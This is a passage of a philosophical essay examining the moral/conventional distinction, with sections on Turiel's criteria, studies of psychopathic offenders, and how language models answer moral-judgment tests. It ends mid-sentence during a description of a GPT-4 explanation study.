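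That may be a fair defense of the evolutionary hypothesis, but it does little to refute Turiel. A person who calls an approved beating "bad" rather than "extremely bad" still thinks it is wrong despite the approval. To show that the marks can occur separately, Fessler and colleagues need people who stop thinking the act is wrong but still think it is unjust. In the table, between 2 and 23 percent of responses no longer condemned the act, depending on the society and the question, but the researchers did not ask about injustice.

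Piazza and Sousa need to show that the people who changed their answers had also changed their view of the injustice. They suggest that if an authority approves of a man slapping his wife, participants may suppose that the authority knows of some good reason for it. This is possible, but it does not explain the effect of distance nearly as well. Moving a beating to another century does not suggest that the man had a good reason, but in five of the seven societies, more people stopped condemning acts when they were long ago or far away than when an authority had approved them. Participants might have imagined that customs were different there, but accepting the beating for that reason would be the kind of exception that Turiel's account rules out.

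### Is it only a matter of how bad the act seems?

If permission and distance affect how bad an act seems, perhaps perceived badness explains the moral pattern. People may say that anything they consider very bad is wrong everywhere and that nobody could permit it. Schoolyard studies would not reveal this if their moral transgressions were usually more serious than their conventional ones. *Confounds in moral/conventional studies* argues that attempts to prove the distinction are systematically confounded, and seriousness is an obvious possible confound.

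Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker tried to control for seriousness by comparing moral and conventional transgressions that children thought were equally serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes its account from the philosopher David Shoemaker, the children did not distinguish the two by whether the wrongness of an act depended on a rule, by how obligatory the behavior was or by the reasons they gave. They tended to treat the conventional behavior as more obligatory.

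This result would be a serious problem for the test if it held up, but it comes from a single conference paper, which Fitton and Dowker presented in Liverpool in 2002, and that is weak evidence against dozens of published studies. The result also doesn't quite fit the idea that seriousness alone determined the answers, because equally serious acts should then have seemed equally obligatory.

Matching acts for seriousness can also change what kind of acts they are. Most breaches of convention seem minor to children, so a researcher has to pair an unusually grave breach with an ordinary moral transgression, or an ordinary breach with a trivial moral transgression, such as taking a pencil. If a child thinks a breach of convention is as bad as hitting, that may be because the child thinks it would upset somebody. The child would then have a moral reason to condemn it, even though the researchers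 classed it as conventional.

The survey by Kelly and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that the amount of harm explains the answers. Eighty-six percent of people said that pulling hair was not OK even when nobody had prohibited it, but only 42 percent said the same about injuring commandos, which usually does more harm. How bad the act seemed cannot on its own explain why permission made a difference, even if training commandos seems like a good reason for rough treatment. The same people rated the abuse as much less bad when the sergeant's superiors allowed it than when they forbade it, so how bad it seemed depended partly on the permission.

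## Why should these answers count as evidence of a moral concept?

Suppose the marks of a moral rule always occurred together, so that everyone who thought an act was wrong even if a teacher allowed it also thought it was wrong in every other country. This would show that people make two kinds of judgment about rules, but not that either kind should be called "moral".

Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who disagreed about them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he did nothing to settle their disagreements. He neither analyzed what people ordinarily mean by "moral" nor argued that they should mean something else. His collaborator Judith Smetana accurately described the criteria as "hypothesized to differentiate moral and conventional rules", but that hypothesis needs support. Psychologists call this a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures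 what its users think it measures.

Stich poses a dilemma for Turiel. If "moral judgment" has its ordinary meaning, Turiel cannot simply decide how to recognize one. If it is a technical term for any judgment with the right pattern of answers, he can define it as he likes, but then the discovery that four-year-olds make "moral judgments" is no evidence that they make moral judgments in the ordinary sense.

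Children's different answers about swings and pajamas count against the view that they treat all rules alike, whatever one calls the two groups of rules. But it takes more to show that they have a moral concept. A trained dog can pick out suitcases that contain cocaine, but it has no concept of an illegal drug. Children might likewise sort transgressions by some feature that usually accompanies moral wrongs, such as somebody crying.

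Adults' own use of the word "moral" is little help in checking the test. In a 2008 study, Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues told participants to call an issue moral if they thought its rightness or wrongness was non-negotiable and objectively grounded. Stich reports that 72 percent then classified the death penalty as nonmoral, 64 percent classified euthanasia that way, and 10 percent classified rape that way. Some participants probably did not understand the instructions, since it is hard to believe that one in ten thought rape was a matter of taste.

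### Is moral judgment like gold?

Chemists did not find out what gold is by studying how people use the word. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that "gold" and "water" refer to natural kinds, categories whose members share properties because of some underlying cause, and that scientists have to discover what those properties are. Kelly and colleagues suggested that one could read Turiel's research in the same way. The argument has five steps:

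1. Psychologists start with judgments that almost anyone would call moral, such as that it is wrong to push a child off a swing, and with others that almost anyone would call conventional.
2. They look for properties that most of the moral examples share and most of the others lack. Authority independence and generalizability seem to be two.
3. They check whether these properties also occur together in other people's judgments and for other transgressions. If so, some underlying cause probably links them.
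4. They put forward the hypothesis that moral judgment is a natural kind and that these properties are its essential features.
5. They use the properties to classify less obvious cases, and even to correct their first examples, as chemists did when they found that fool's gold is not gold.

If this argument works, Turiel does not need the philosophers to agree. Where he found his criteria would not matter, as long as they picked out a real division in people's thinking. Stich knows of no evidence that Turiel saw his project this way. Stich offers the argument as a way to strengthen the project, then argues that it fails.

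The third step is the weakest, because researchers found exceptions when they used stories set outside the schoolyard. Theriault and Young (2018) raise a more general problem: psychologists have largely ignored the limits of the particular stories they use. An experiment with 40 children and four stories may show how other children would answer the same four stories, but not how anyone would answer different ones. Theriault and Young therefore conclude that the original findings never supported claims about a moral domain. This criticism is fair to any single experiment but too harsh on the literature as a whole, since different teams have used different stories. However, most teams chose similar stories about schoolyard behavior.

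The philosopher Victor Kumar, in *Moral Judgment as a Natural Kind* (2015), tries to save the argument with a different set of properties. He argues that someone who judges an act morally wrong thinks of the wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. "Objective" here means that if two people disagree about the act, at least one is mistaken. Kumar leaves harm off the list because he thinks people can use moral concepts before they have any theory of what makes acts wrong. He can therefore accept that many people in Recife and Ulan Bator moralize harmless acts.

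Kumar also allows for exceptions. He calls moral judgment a "homeostatic property cluster", a term philosophers use for kinds, such as animal species, whose members tend to share a set of properties because something keeps those properties together. An individual member may lack some of them and still belong to the kind, as a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. On this view, a few moral judgments could lack one of the features without refuting the theory.

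Stich is not persuaded. Researchers test whether people think morality is objective by telling them that somebody disagrees with them and asking whether one of the two must be wrong. The answers vary with the participant's age and with how controversial the issue is. Kumar had anticipated part of this objection, suggesting that people who won't call either side mistaken about abortion may only doubt that argument can settle the matter. But these studies did not also ask participants about authority or other places, and when Stich wrote in 2019, nobody had tested whether all four features occur together.

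Stich also rejects seriousness as a mark of moral judgment, because people judge some breaches of convention to be worse than some moral transgressions. And he asks what it could mean for the features to "usually" go together, because nobody can count all the transgressions people have committed, let alone all the possible ones.

This last objection asks too much. Biologists can say that birds usually fly without counting every possible bird, because they know enough about wings and evolution to explain why birds usually fly and why penguins don't. Kumar lacks such an explanation. He says that the four features tend to occur together because of how the human mind works, but until somebody finds out how the mind does this, there is no good way to tell an exception from a counterexample.

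By 2024 Stich had gone further, concluding that there is no such thing as moral judgment and that scientists should stop using the term. Doctors could improve on the early tests for Covid, he writes, because there was one disease to detect. But Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley have argued that the judgments people intuitively call moral belong to many kinds, with different psychological and neurological properties. If they are right, nobody can build a better test for moral judgment, because there is no single thing to detect.

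This leaves open whether someone can have or lack a moral concept. Weeds are not a natural kind, since dandelions and bindweed belong together only because gardeners don't want them. Still, a person can have or lack the concept of a weed, and we could test for it by asking whether a dandelion would be a weed if somebody had planted it for salad. That question works because it bears on what makes a plant a weed. Turiel's test could work in the same way if rules and authorities are part of what makes an act a breach of convention but not part of what makes it morally wrong.

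### What the judgment rests on

Nicholas Southwood proposed an account of this sort in a 2011 paper, also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The legal philosopher W. A. Edmundson explains it in a review for the online journal Jotwell. Southwood thinks moral judgments differ from conventional ones in their grounds, the considerations that the person making the judgment takes to justify it. He rejects the views that they differ in form, for example by being universal, or in subject matter, for example by being about respect for persons.

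A conventional judgment rests at least partly on a presumed social practice. An Oxford don who objects when a guest passes the port to the right may have no defense except that dons pass it to the left. A moral judgment does not rest on a practice in this way, though it may still depend on one indirectly, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

Australians drive on the left. Suppose Maya, an Australian, thinks it is wrong to drive on the right there. She also thinks it is fine to drive on the right in France, and that it would be fine in Australia if the government moved all the traffic to the other side. By both of Turiel's main criteria, her judgment is conventional. But her reason for thinking it wrong is that "you could kill somebody." Her principle is that people should not needlessly endanger others, and she doesn't think this principle depends on any custom. The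 custom only determines which side is dangerous. In Southwood's phrase, such a practice serves to "activate the conditions" under which a moral principle applies, so Maya's judgment is moral.

Her neighbor Tom also thinks it is wrong to drive on the right, but only because it is against the law. Edmundson notes that on Southwood's account legal judgments are hardly ever moral ones, because part of their ground is that a certain practice exists. Turiel's usual questions would not separate Maya from Tom, but other questions would:

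| Question about driving on the right | Maya: "You could kill somebody" | Tom: "It's the law" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong in France? | No | No |
| What if Australia switched sides and everyone knew? | OK then | OK then |
| What if the law changed overnight but no other driver had heard? | Still wrong | OK then |
| What if the road were clearly empty for miles? | Probably OK | Still wrong |

Southwood's account also suggests why Turiel's questions work as well as they do for simpler acts. Being pushed off a swing hurts whatever the conventions are, so a child who still calls the push wrong when the rule is removed gives some evidence that the judgment never depended on the rule. But in driving, property and punishment, conventions or authorities help determine who wrongs whom, so someone who judges for moral reasons may still give conventional answers.

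Rosas similarly argues that rules about corporal punishment, like those governing the whippings and spankings in the survey by Kelly and colleagues, plausibly depend on authority in a way that rules against harming the innocent do not.

People who defend their conventions by appealing to general values are a harder case for the account. Edmundson imagines a don who justifies passing the port to the left entirely by some universal value that the custom serves. Calling this a moral judgment would be odd, but the don's grounds do not seem to rest on a practice. Southwood replies that such a defense leaves out the fact that the practices are *ours* and that we are attached to them.

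That may be true of port, but it is less convincing for manners in general. *Doing What's Done* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), describes several philosophers who think manners matter morally, including Karen Stohr, who holds that "principles of manners are moral principles". In *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, Lovett argues that people should tip in America and queue in England because this is how they do their fair share toward obligations everyone has together, such as making sure workers earn enough. A person who agrees with Lovett has a moral objection to customers who don't tip in New York, but could still say there is nothing wrong with not tipping where nobody tips. Conventional answers therefore do not show that a person lacks moral reasons for following a rule.

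### One kind of rule among others

Some philosophers doubt that moral rules are distinct from social ones. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joseph Heath holds in *Following the Rules* that moral rules are a subset of the social norms people accept, which also include rules of etiquette and even norms of reasoning. Heath proposes that humans have a "normative control system" for following all these rules.

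According to David Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Heath argued in 2017 that philosophers have read too much into Turiel's work. On Heath's reading, Turiel counts only a small number of transgressions as moral, and in his later writings he qualifies the distinction in ways that philosophers have largely ignored. If so, we may learn little from Turiel's results about keeping appointments, respecting privacy or repaying favors, which are much less like hitting someone but are a large part of what people ordinarily call morality.

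Recent experiments give Heath some support. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025) found that an authority's endorsement hardly affected people's judgments, as Turiel would expect. But participants judged even harmful acts more acceptable when they learned that there was a consensus in favor of them, particularly when the acts were set in distant times or alien settings. If people thought of moral rules as independent of social approval, consensus should have mattered as little as authority did. However, participants may have taken the consensus as evidence about the act. If everyone in an unfamiliar society accepts a painful ritual, the people who undergo it presumably accept it too.

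A defender of the distinction can also agree with Heath that moral rules are social norms, since people can still tell one kind of social norm from another. In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) say that a group has a norm when a significant proportion of its members accept a certain principle. They contrast this with moral philosophers' occasional use of "norm" for a principle that is valid whether or not anyone accepts it. The rule against hitting is one of a school's norms because the people there accept it. That does not settle whether the children think hitting is wrong *because* people accept the rule, which is what Turiel's questions test.

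Sackris denies that people draw any meaningful distinction between moral and conventional transgressions. If they did, he argues, brain activity should differ between moral judgments and other kinds, and the evidence suggests it doesn't. Joshua Greene, a leading researcher on the neuroscience of moral judgment, has written that his field "does not study a distinctive set of cognitive processes". Sackris knows of only one study that looked for the distinction in brain activity, by White and colleagues in 2017, and it found that both kinds of judgment largely use the same areas. He thinks how people regard a rule probably depends more on the context in which they meet it than on its content.

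This is a serious argument against a separate moral faculty, and it counts against Turiel insofar as he claimed that there are "domain-specific" cognitive processes. But it does not show that people fail to draw the distinction. People presumably use the same general abilities to work out that 17 is odd and that 18 is even, and a brain scan showing this would not mean that they can't tell odd numbers from even ones. Having a concept depends on what a person can distinguish and infer, and one general-purpose system could support many concepts.

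Sackris recognizes that defenders of the distinction may give up the claim about the brain. Against those who do, he has a second argument, based on the surveys in which adults applied Turiel's criteria inconsistently. These surveys are a good reason not to treat the criteria as a definition, but they do not show that people condemn whipping and wearing pajamas for the same reasons.

### Failing with the concept, passing without it

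Some people may give the "wrong" answers because of their philosophical beliefs. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict, in a 1934 passage that Sackris quotes, called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". Someone who believed this and answered Turiel's questions consistently would say that hitting is all right in a society that approves of it, and a researcher would classify that judgment as conventional. But Benedict had a theory about moral concepts, so it would be bizarre to conclude that she had none.

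Kumar responds that extreme relativism is a proposal to revise the ordinary concept of morality. He doesn't think it provides concrete examples of judgments that seem moral but apply only locally. This reply may be enough to defend his account of how most people think. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a particular person has a moral concept, because that person may be a relativist.

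The answers also depend on whose standards people think the question is about. Sackris describes a 2021 study in which Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian asked participants about a moral transgression in another time or place. Participants readily condemned it when asked for their personal judgment, but treated it more like a breach of convention when explicitly asked to evaluate it in the context of that time or place. Whether someone passes the test might therefore depend on which question they are asked.

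Southwood's account suggests that it would help to ask for reasons. A relativist will probably say that pushing a child off a swing is wrong because it hurts. But Edmundson takes the relevant grounds to include those a person would offer if pressed, and an interviewer who keeps asking why pain matters may eventually hear that society says so. Some eminent philosophers might give the same answer. Nieswandt, in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, describes moral conventionalists as believing that social practices assign many rights and duties and play an important part in justifying them. Philosophers often count Hobbes, Hume and Rawls as conventionalists, and it would be absurd to deny that they made moral judgments. The interviewer should probably stop at the reasons people would ordinarily act on, without asking why those count as reasons.

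Religious believers present a similar difficulty. A woman who believes that killing is wrong because God forbids it will say that no teacher or government could make it right, so she passes the usual test. But she may also believe that Abraham would have done nothing wrong by obeying God's command in Genesis to sacrifice his son. If the interviewer asks about God's commands, her judgment about killing looks dependent on authority.

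A defender of the test can reply that the woman does not think of God as one of the variable opinions or institutions that Gewirth had in mind. This reply is reasonable, but it requires researchers to decide which authorities count. They cannot do that without taking a view on what morality is, which they had hoped to learn from the test.

People can also pass the test without making a moral judgment. Sackris observes that parents teach small children never to touch a stove or an electrical outlet, and present these rules as absolute and applying everywhere. A child could well say that touching a hot stove would be wrong at a friend's house too, and wrong even if a teacher allowed it. These answers count as moral on the test, but the rule is about the child's own safety. The child's reason ("I'd get burned") might reveal this, but the criterion judgments would not. The rule also seems to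 have all four of Kumar's features. Kumar could exclude it because he thinks that by definition people do not generally have moral duties to themselves, but then his four features are not enough to define a moral judgment.

An adult can know that the interviewer expects "still wrong" whenever somebody gets hurt and "it depends" whenever the story is about clothes or manners. Anyone who has taken a course in developmental psychology could give these answers without caring whether people get hurt. An offender hoping for parole would have a reason to do so, and a language model could have learned the pattern from text.

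Part of the problem is that the standard questions change only things that should make no difference to a moral wrong, such as who permits the act and where it happens, and not the things that should. Suppose the boy on the swing has asked his friend to push him off so that he can land in a big pile of leaves. A child who has only memorized that pushing people off swings is wrong whatever the teacher says will say that this push is wrong too. A child who knows why the original push was wrong will probably say that this one is fine.

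## Does failing the test mean that a moral concept is missing?

Murderers can usually say that murder is wrong. If they say so without any sign of guilt, we may wonder whether they mean the same thing by "wrong" as other people do. Psychopaths raise this question most sharply, and since 1995 researchers have used the moral/conventional task to try to answer it.

Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist. According to Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the checklist's items include superficial charm, manipulativeness, pathological lying, impulsivity and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, but clinicians use a conventional cutoff. Fewer than one person in a hundred reaches it, yet those who do make up a disproportionate share of prisoners. Psychopaths typically reason normally and seem to understand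 the rules they break.

This combination matters to philosophers because many of them are internalists, who hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby motivated, at least a little, not to do it. A psychopath who judges that stealing is wrong but feels nothing against doing it would be a counterexample. Internalists can reply that such a person only reports what other people call wrong. To defend this reply, they needed evidence other than behavior of what psychopaths think, and the moral/conventional task seemed to provide it.

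### Ten psychopathic offenders

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all of them faced charges of murder or manslaughter. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopathic participants as psychiatric hospital patients with the legal classification "Psychopathic Disorder".

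Blair used the familiar stories about schoolchildren doing things such as hitting each other or talking in class. He asked whether the act was OK, how bad it was and why, and whether it would be OK if the teacher allowed it. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do. The psychopathic offenders hardly distinguished between moral and conventional transgressions, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when giving reasons.

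Blair had expected psychopaths to say that a teacher could permit hitting. They made the opposite mistake, tending to deny that any of the transgressions would be acceptable, whoever allowed them (Levy 2013, *Psychopaths and blame*). Blair thought they were trying to improve their chances of early release by showing that they now took every rule seriously.

This explanation is incomplete, because the other ten offenders presumably wanted to be released too, yet they said that children could talk in class if the teacher allowed it. Perhaps only the psychopathic offenders tried to deceive Blair, in which case their answers reveal little about their concepts. Or perhaps both groups wanted to make a good impression, but only the psychopathic offenders didn't know how. Anyone who understood the rule would realize that objecting to children talking with their teacher's permission makes a person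 look odd rather than reformed. With ten people in each group, it is hard to decide between these possibilities.

Blair reported similar results in 1997 for children with psychopathic tendencies, whom he compared with children who had other emotional and behavioral problems. The children had no prospect of parole to motivate deception, so this is some evidence that deception isn't the whole explanation, though children also like to please adults.

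In 1995, Blair concluded that the psychopath "has not constructed the moral domain", in Turiel's sense of a separate set of moral concepts. Sackris found 1,830 works that cite the paper. Philosophers have used the idea that psychopaths cannot make moral judgments to argue both for and against the view that moral judgment comes from reasoning, but Blair's ten psychopaths are a small sample on which to base these arguments.

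### Are psychopaths to blame?

Some philosophers inferred that psychopaths are not responsible for their crimes. "For psychopaths, all offences are merely conventional," Neil Levy wrote in 2007. He argued that they think harming people is wrong only because it is against the rules, so stealing seems no worse to them than double-parking. In 2004, Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett had accepted that psychopathic offenders know what the law forbids, but argued that people who fail to understand how moral wrongs differ from conventional ones "cannot be considered to be moral agents". All three think that criminal responsibility requires moral responsibility, so they conclude that psychopaths are not criminally responsible either.

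The psychopathic offenders in Blair's study said that the teacher could not lift the rule against hitting, and they said the same about the rule against talking in class. Someone who thought the rule against hitting was merely conventional should have said that she could lift it. Taken at face value, their answers suggest that they think every rule is a moral one, which would give them more reason than most people to behave well. To reach Levy's conclusion, one has to assume that the answers were insincere and that the offenders really believed all rules are conventional. In his 2013 paper, Levy acknowledges that the results might instead mean that psychopaths regard all norms as moral.

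Even if Levy's original description is right, it may not excuse anybody. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols point out that people blame and punish those who break conventional rules, and they ask why psychopaths can't be blamed on the same grounds. Heidi Maibom likewise thinks it is enough for psychopaths to know that norms forbid certain acts and that breaking them can lead to sanctions.

Levy describes a reply to this. Jumping a queue is wrong partly because the others in it reasonably expect everyone to follow the rule and have planned accordingly. Someone who can't appreciate this moral reason deserves only the kind of blame people deserve for breaking the most trivial conventions, such as rules of fashion. The reply works if psychopaths can't see why other people's plans and distress matter. But an offender's opinion about whether a teacher can permit talking is poor evidence that the offender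 can't see this.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Victor Kumar (2016) argues that Blair's studies indicate that psychopaths do not fully grasp moral concepts, but not that they completely fail to grasp them. He calls their verdicts "proto moral judgments".

The direction of the error fits this view better than it fits Levy's. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal a dog doesn't have an adult's concept of a dog, but does know something about dogs. Similarly, a person who says that no teacher could permit either hitting or talking in class has the idea that some wrongs don't depend on authority, but applies it too widely. Blair's participants gave the expected answers about authority for the moral stories and failed on the conventional ones, so if they lacked a concept, it may have been the concept of a convention.

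In *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, David Shoemaker (2011) doubts that the task can support any of these conclusions about blame, and argues that theorists have relied too heavily on the distinction. He objects in particular to the role of seriousness in Blair's version of the task, because a breach of convention can seem as serious as a moral transgression.

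A school principal obsessed with discipline might say that talking in class is as bad as hitting, so an offender who says this may have unusual priorities without lacking a moral concept. But this objection does not apply to the question about the teacher's permission, and the psychopathic offenders gave unusual answers to that question too.

### What if they can't call everything wrong?

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) dealt with deception by changing the format so that participants could not impress anyone by condemning every act. They gave 109 incarcerated offenders, who varied in how psychopathic they were, a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong independently of any rule, and had them sort the list accordingly.

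The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on the test. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would detect a correlation of 0.3 about nine times out of ten. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a large deficit, though the researchers could have missed a small one. They concluded that there is too little evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

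The two formats can give different results for the same person. The table shows how several imaginary offenders would respond.

| The offender | Is talking in class OK if the teacher allows it? | Can they pick out the moral half of a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the difference and answers honestly | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the difference but wants to look strict | No | Yes |
| Thinks nobody can waive any rule, but that the rule against hitting matters most | No | Probably |
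| Cannot tell the two kinds of rule apart and wants to look strict | No | Only by guessing |
| Cares about neither rule but knows what most people think | Whatever makes the best impression | Yes |

Three of these offenders would fail Blair's version for different reasons, and only one of them lacks the distinction. Sorting the list separates that offender from the rest, but it cannot show whether someone thinks hitting is wrong or has only noticed that other people think so.

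This second weakness is the basis of Levy's main objection. Blair asked offenders what they themselves thought, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked them whether ordinary people would think an act was wrong independently of the rules. Levy compares the second task to the work of an anthropologist, who can learn how a society uses moral language without sharing any of its moral beliefs. A psychopath who has learned which acts other people call morally wrong may not believe that they are wrong, and a person cannot know something they don't believe.

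This is a good objection to the claim that psychopaths have moral *knowledge*, but having a concept does not require belief. An atheist who thinks nothing is a sin can still have the concept of sin, and may be better than many believers at saying what would count as one. If psychopaths sort transgressions by understanding what makes an act morally wrong in other people's eyes, they have the concept even if they reject that morality. They may not have it if they only remember what people usually say about particular acts. It is hard to tell which they are doing from their answers to a list of transgressions, especially if the acts are familiar.

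Levy also thinks that telling participants to put half of the acts in each category made the task easier. Someone who would otherwise put everything in one category could infer from the instruction that this was a mistake, and roughly how big. He reports that intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in participants' responses, as one would expect if they were partly working out how other people use words.

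Total psychopathy scores can also hide a difference, because they combine emotional coldness with traits such as impulsivity that may have nothing to do with understanding rules. Aharoni and colleagues found that some components of psychopathy did predict performance. According to Levy, one was the affective component, which concerns shallow emotions and lack of empathy. Offenders who scored higher on it did worse. This gives some support to Blair's explanation, which was about that component. But testing several components separately makes a chance finding more likely, so it would help to see the same result in another sample.

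### Later evidence

Levy describes a study in which adolescents high in psychopathy could tell moral from conventional transgressions in some ways, but did not reliably use authority independence to do it. He thinks we should expect this from people with little empathy. Someone who doesn't see the victim's pain as a reason against pushing has no basis for judging it wrong once the rule is gone, but can still learn from other people which acts count as moral wrongs.

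Adolescents may also be worse than adults at hiding what they think. An article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The adults' reasoning may have matured, or they may have learned to give more acceptable answers. If the latter, an adult's success on the test is weaker evidence that they grasp the moral concept than it appears to be.

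Asking people separately about their own views and society's views would help address Levy's objection. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people differ from others only in their personal standards, psychopathy should be unrelated to answers about society. The results suggest that psychopathic people differ in both their standards and their understanding of what society considers right. However, the participants were not offenders, and the researchers did not ask whether permission would make a wrong act acceptable.

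Reviews of the wider literature have found no large deficit in psychopaths' moral judgment. In 2013 Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong examined studies that used the moral/conventional task and five other kinds of test. They concluded that any deficits "seem subtle", much subtler than one would expect from psychopaths' behavior, and that there may be no specific deficit at all. Larsen cites two later reviews with similar conclusions, one of which describes the differences as "by no means robust".

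Sinnott-Armstrong has since come to the less reassuring view that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and do not make moral judgments in the same sense as other people. He bases this on a priming task, in which people respond to something shortly after seeing a word. He and his collaborators used it because they wanted a test that offenders could not easily fake. Among prisoners low in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", automatically produced negative responses in less than a second. Among those high in psychopathy, this effect was much weaker or absent, though they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality.

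This distinction matters in law because many insanity defenses depend on whether a defendant could *appreciate* that an act was wrong, not merely on whether they knew it. On Sinnott-Armstrong's interpretation, psychopaths cannot appreciate this, and he argues that courts should send them to secure treatment facilities instead of punishing them as ordinary criminals. But the priming results are less clearly about concepts, because a quick negative response to the word "murder" is an automatic attitude. A person could have that response without knowing why murder is wrong, and a judge who has heard the word every day for 30 years might stop having it but still understand the concept.

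Another approach is to vary something that should matter to a moral judgment, such as whether a person meant to cause harm. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged harmful accidents to be more permissible than non-psychopathic offenders did. The researchers suggested that psychopaths fail to appreciate what the victim goes through. That may be right, but the psychopathic offenders' unusual answers were arguably more correct, since many people would say that an innocent accident is not wrong, however much it hurts someone.

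## How do language models answer, and do they act accordingly?

A researcher could put Turiel's questions to a language model in an afternoon. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, and those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude will answer almost any question about right and wrong. Testing them also avoids two problems with human subjects, since four-year-olds get bored and prisoners may try to impress a parole board. Yet no published study appears to have given a model the whole interview, with its questions about authority, rules and place.

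Existing studies cover parts of Turiel's test. The closest ones involve rules or authorities but do not compare moral transgressions with conventional ones. Others make that comparison but ask only how wrong the acts are or why they are wrong. Research on models' internal workings is further from the test, since it mostly shows which topics a model can tell apart.

### Rules with a purpose and experts with opinions

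*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) comes closest to the question about rules. Each item in its test set describes a rule and a situation, and the model has to answer whether it is all right to break the rule this time. One rule, which the researchers made up, bans cannonballing into a camp's pool so that the splashing won't ruin the campers' art. Few people can have written about this rule, so a model can't just repeat the usual opinion. It has to work out whether the reason for the rule applies.

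In this test, the rule stays in force and the model looks for exceptions, which is useful to measure but isn't rule contingency. The cannonball rule is also a mixed case, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because the camp could lift the ban but splashing would still ruin the paintings. A model could therefore do well by understanding what rules are for, without distinguishing moral rules from conventions.

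*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how appeals to authority and other cues changed nine models' answers to factual and moral questions. The cues included an expert's endorsement of one answer and a statement that most people chose it. Ideally, a model would follow good cues more often than bad ones. On factual questions, GPT-4o changed its answer 20.9 percent of the time when the cue favored the benchmark's answer and 6.4 percent of the time when the cue opposed it. On moral questions, the figures were 15.3 and 13.1 percent. The other models distinguished about as little between good and bad cues on moral questions, regardless of how capable they were.

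This does not show a failure of authority independence, because the expert gives an opinion about what is wrong, while the teacher in Turiel's interview gives permission. Someone might defer to an experienced doctor about whether it is wrong to withhold a diagnosis, yet deny that any doctor could make cruelty acceptable.

Before any cue, the models also matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time on average, which is close to chance. A model that can't identify the benchmark's answer has no way to pick out which cues to ignore. The result may therefore reflect how hard or debatable the questions were more than it reflects deference.

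### How wrong is a rotary phone?

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of behavior from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Americans had rated the same descriptions in a 2015 survey. Most of them illustrate one of the six concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) in moral foundations theory, the account of morality that Haidt developed after his work on harmless taboos. The rest describe breaches of social norms and were included for comparison.

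On average, the models rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Most models gave breaches of social norms an average rating of about zero. The exceptions were xAI's Grok models and Meta's models, which rated these breaches at least as severely as people did.

So most of these models distinguished breaches of social norms from breaches of care and fairness only by severity, which is a poor guide to whether a judgment is moral. A score of zero doesn't fit the conventional pattern either, because that pattern starts with judging the act wrong.

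One breach in the survey is using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Zero seems the right score, since this breaks no rule that anybody enforces, but we can't infer from a zero here how the same models would rate wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The higher ratings from Grok and Meta's models also don't show that these models mistake conventions for moral rules, because Kirgis did not ask whether the acts would be wrong elsewhere or with permission.

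The models in the study are also old by now. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human average, so newer models may answer differently from those tested.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a 2025 preprint, tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on stories about taboo acts that hurt nobody. Stories of this kind, which Haidt had used in Philadelphia and Brazil, caused problems for Turiel's definition. People often keep condemning such acts after they run out of reasons, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

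The models' judgments resembled people's but were slightly more lenient, with less condemnation of the acts and less support for stopping anyone from doing them. This fits the models' milder ratings of sanctity in Kirgis's survey.

How wrong the models said an act was depended on how much they said it would bother them, not on how harmful they said it was. Haidt found much the same in the groups that moralized his stories most. People who call something revolting in writing tend to call it wrong too, and a model trained on their writing can reproduce that connection, so GPT-5 need not have felt disgust at the dog story to answer as it did.

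These answers suggest that the models' idea of wrongness, like that of many people, extends beyond harm, but they do not show that the models treat the taboos as *moral* matters in Turiel's sense. A model might answer that eating the dog is wrong, but also that it would be fine in a country where everybody does it.

### Explanations that people like

Turiel's interviewers also ask why an act is wrong, and models are very good at answering that. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations by students with explanations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The ten transgressions came from Aharoni's earlier research with offenders. Five were moral, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint and shooting a dog, and five were conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral and eating with one's fingers in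 a restaurant.

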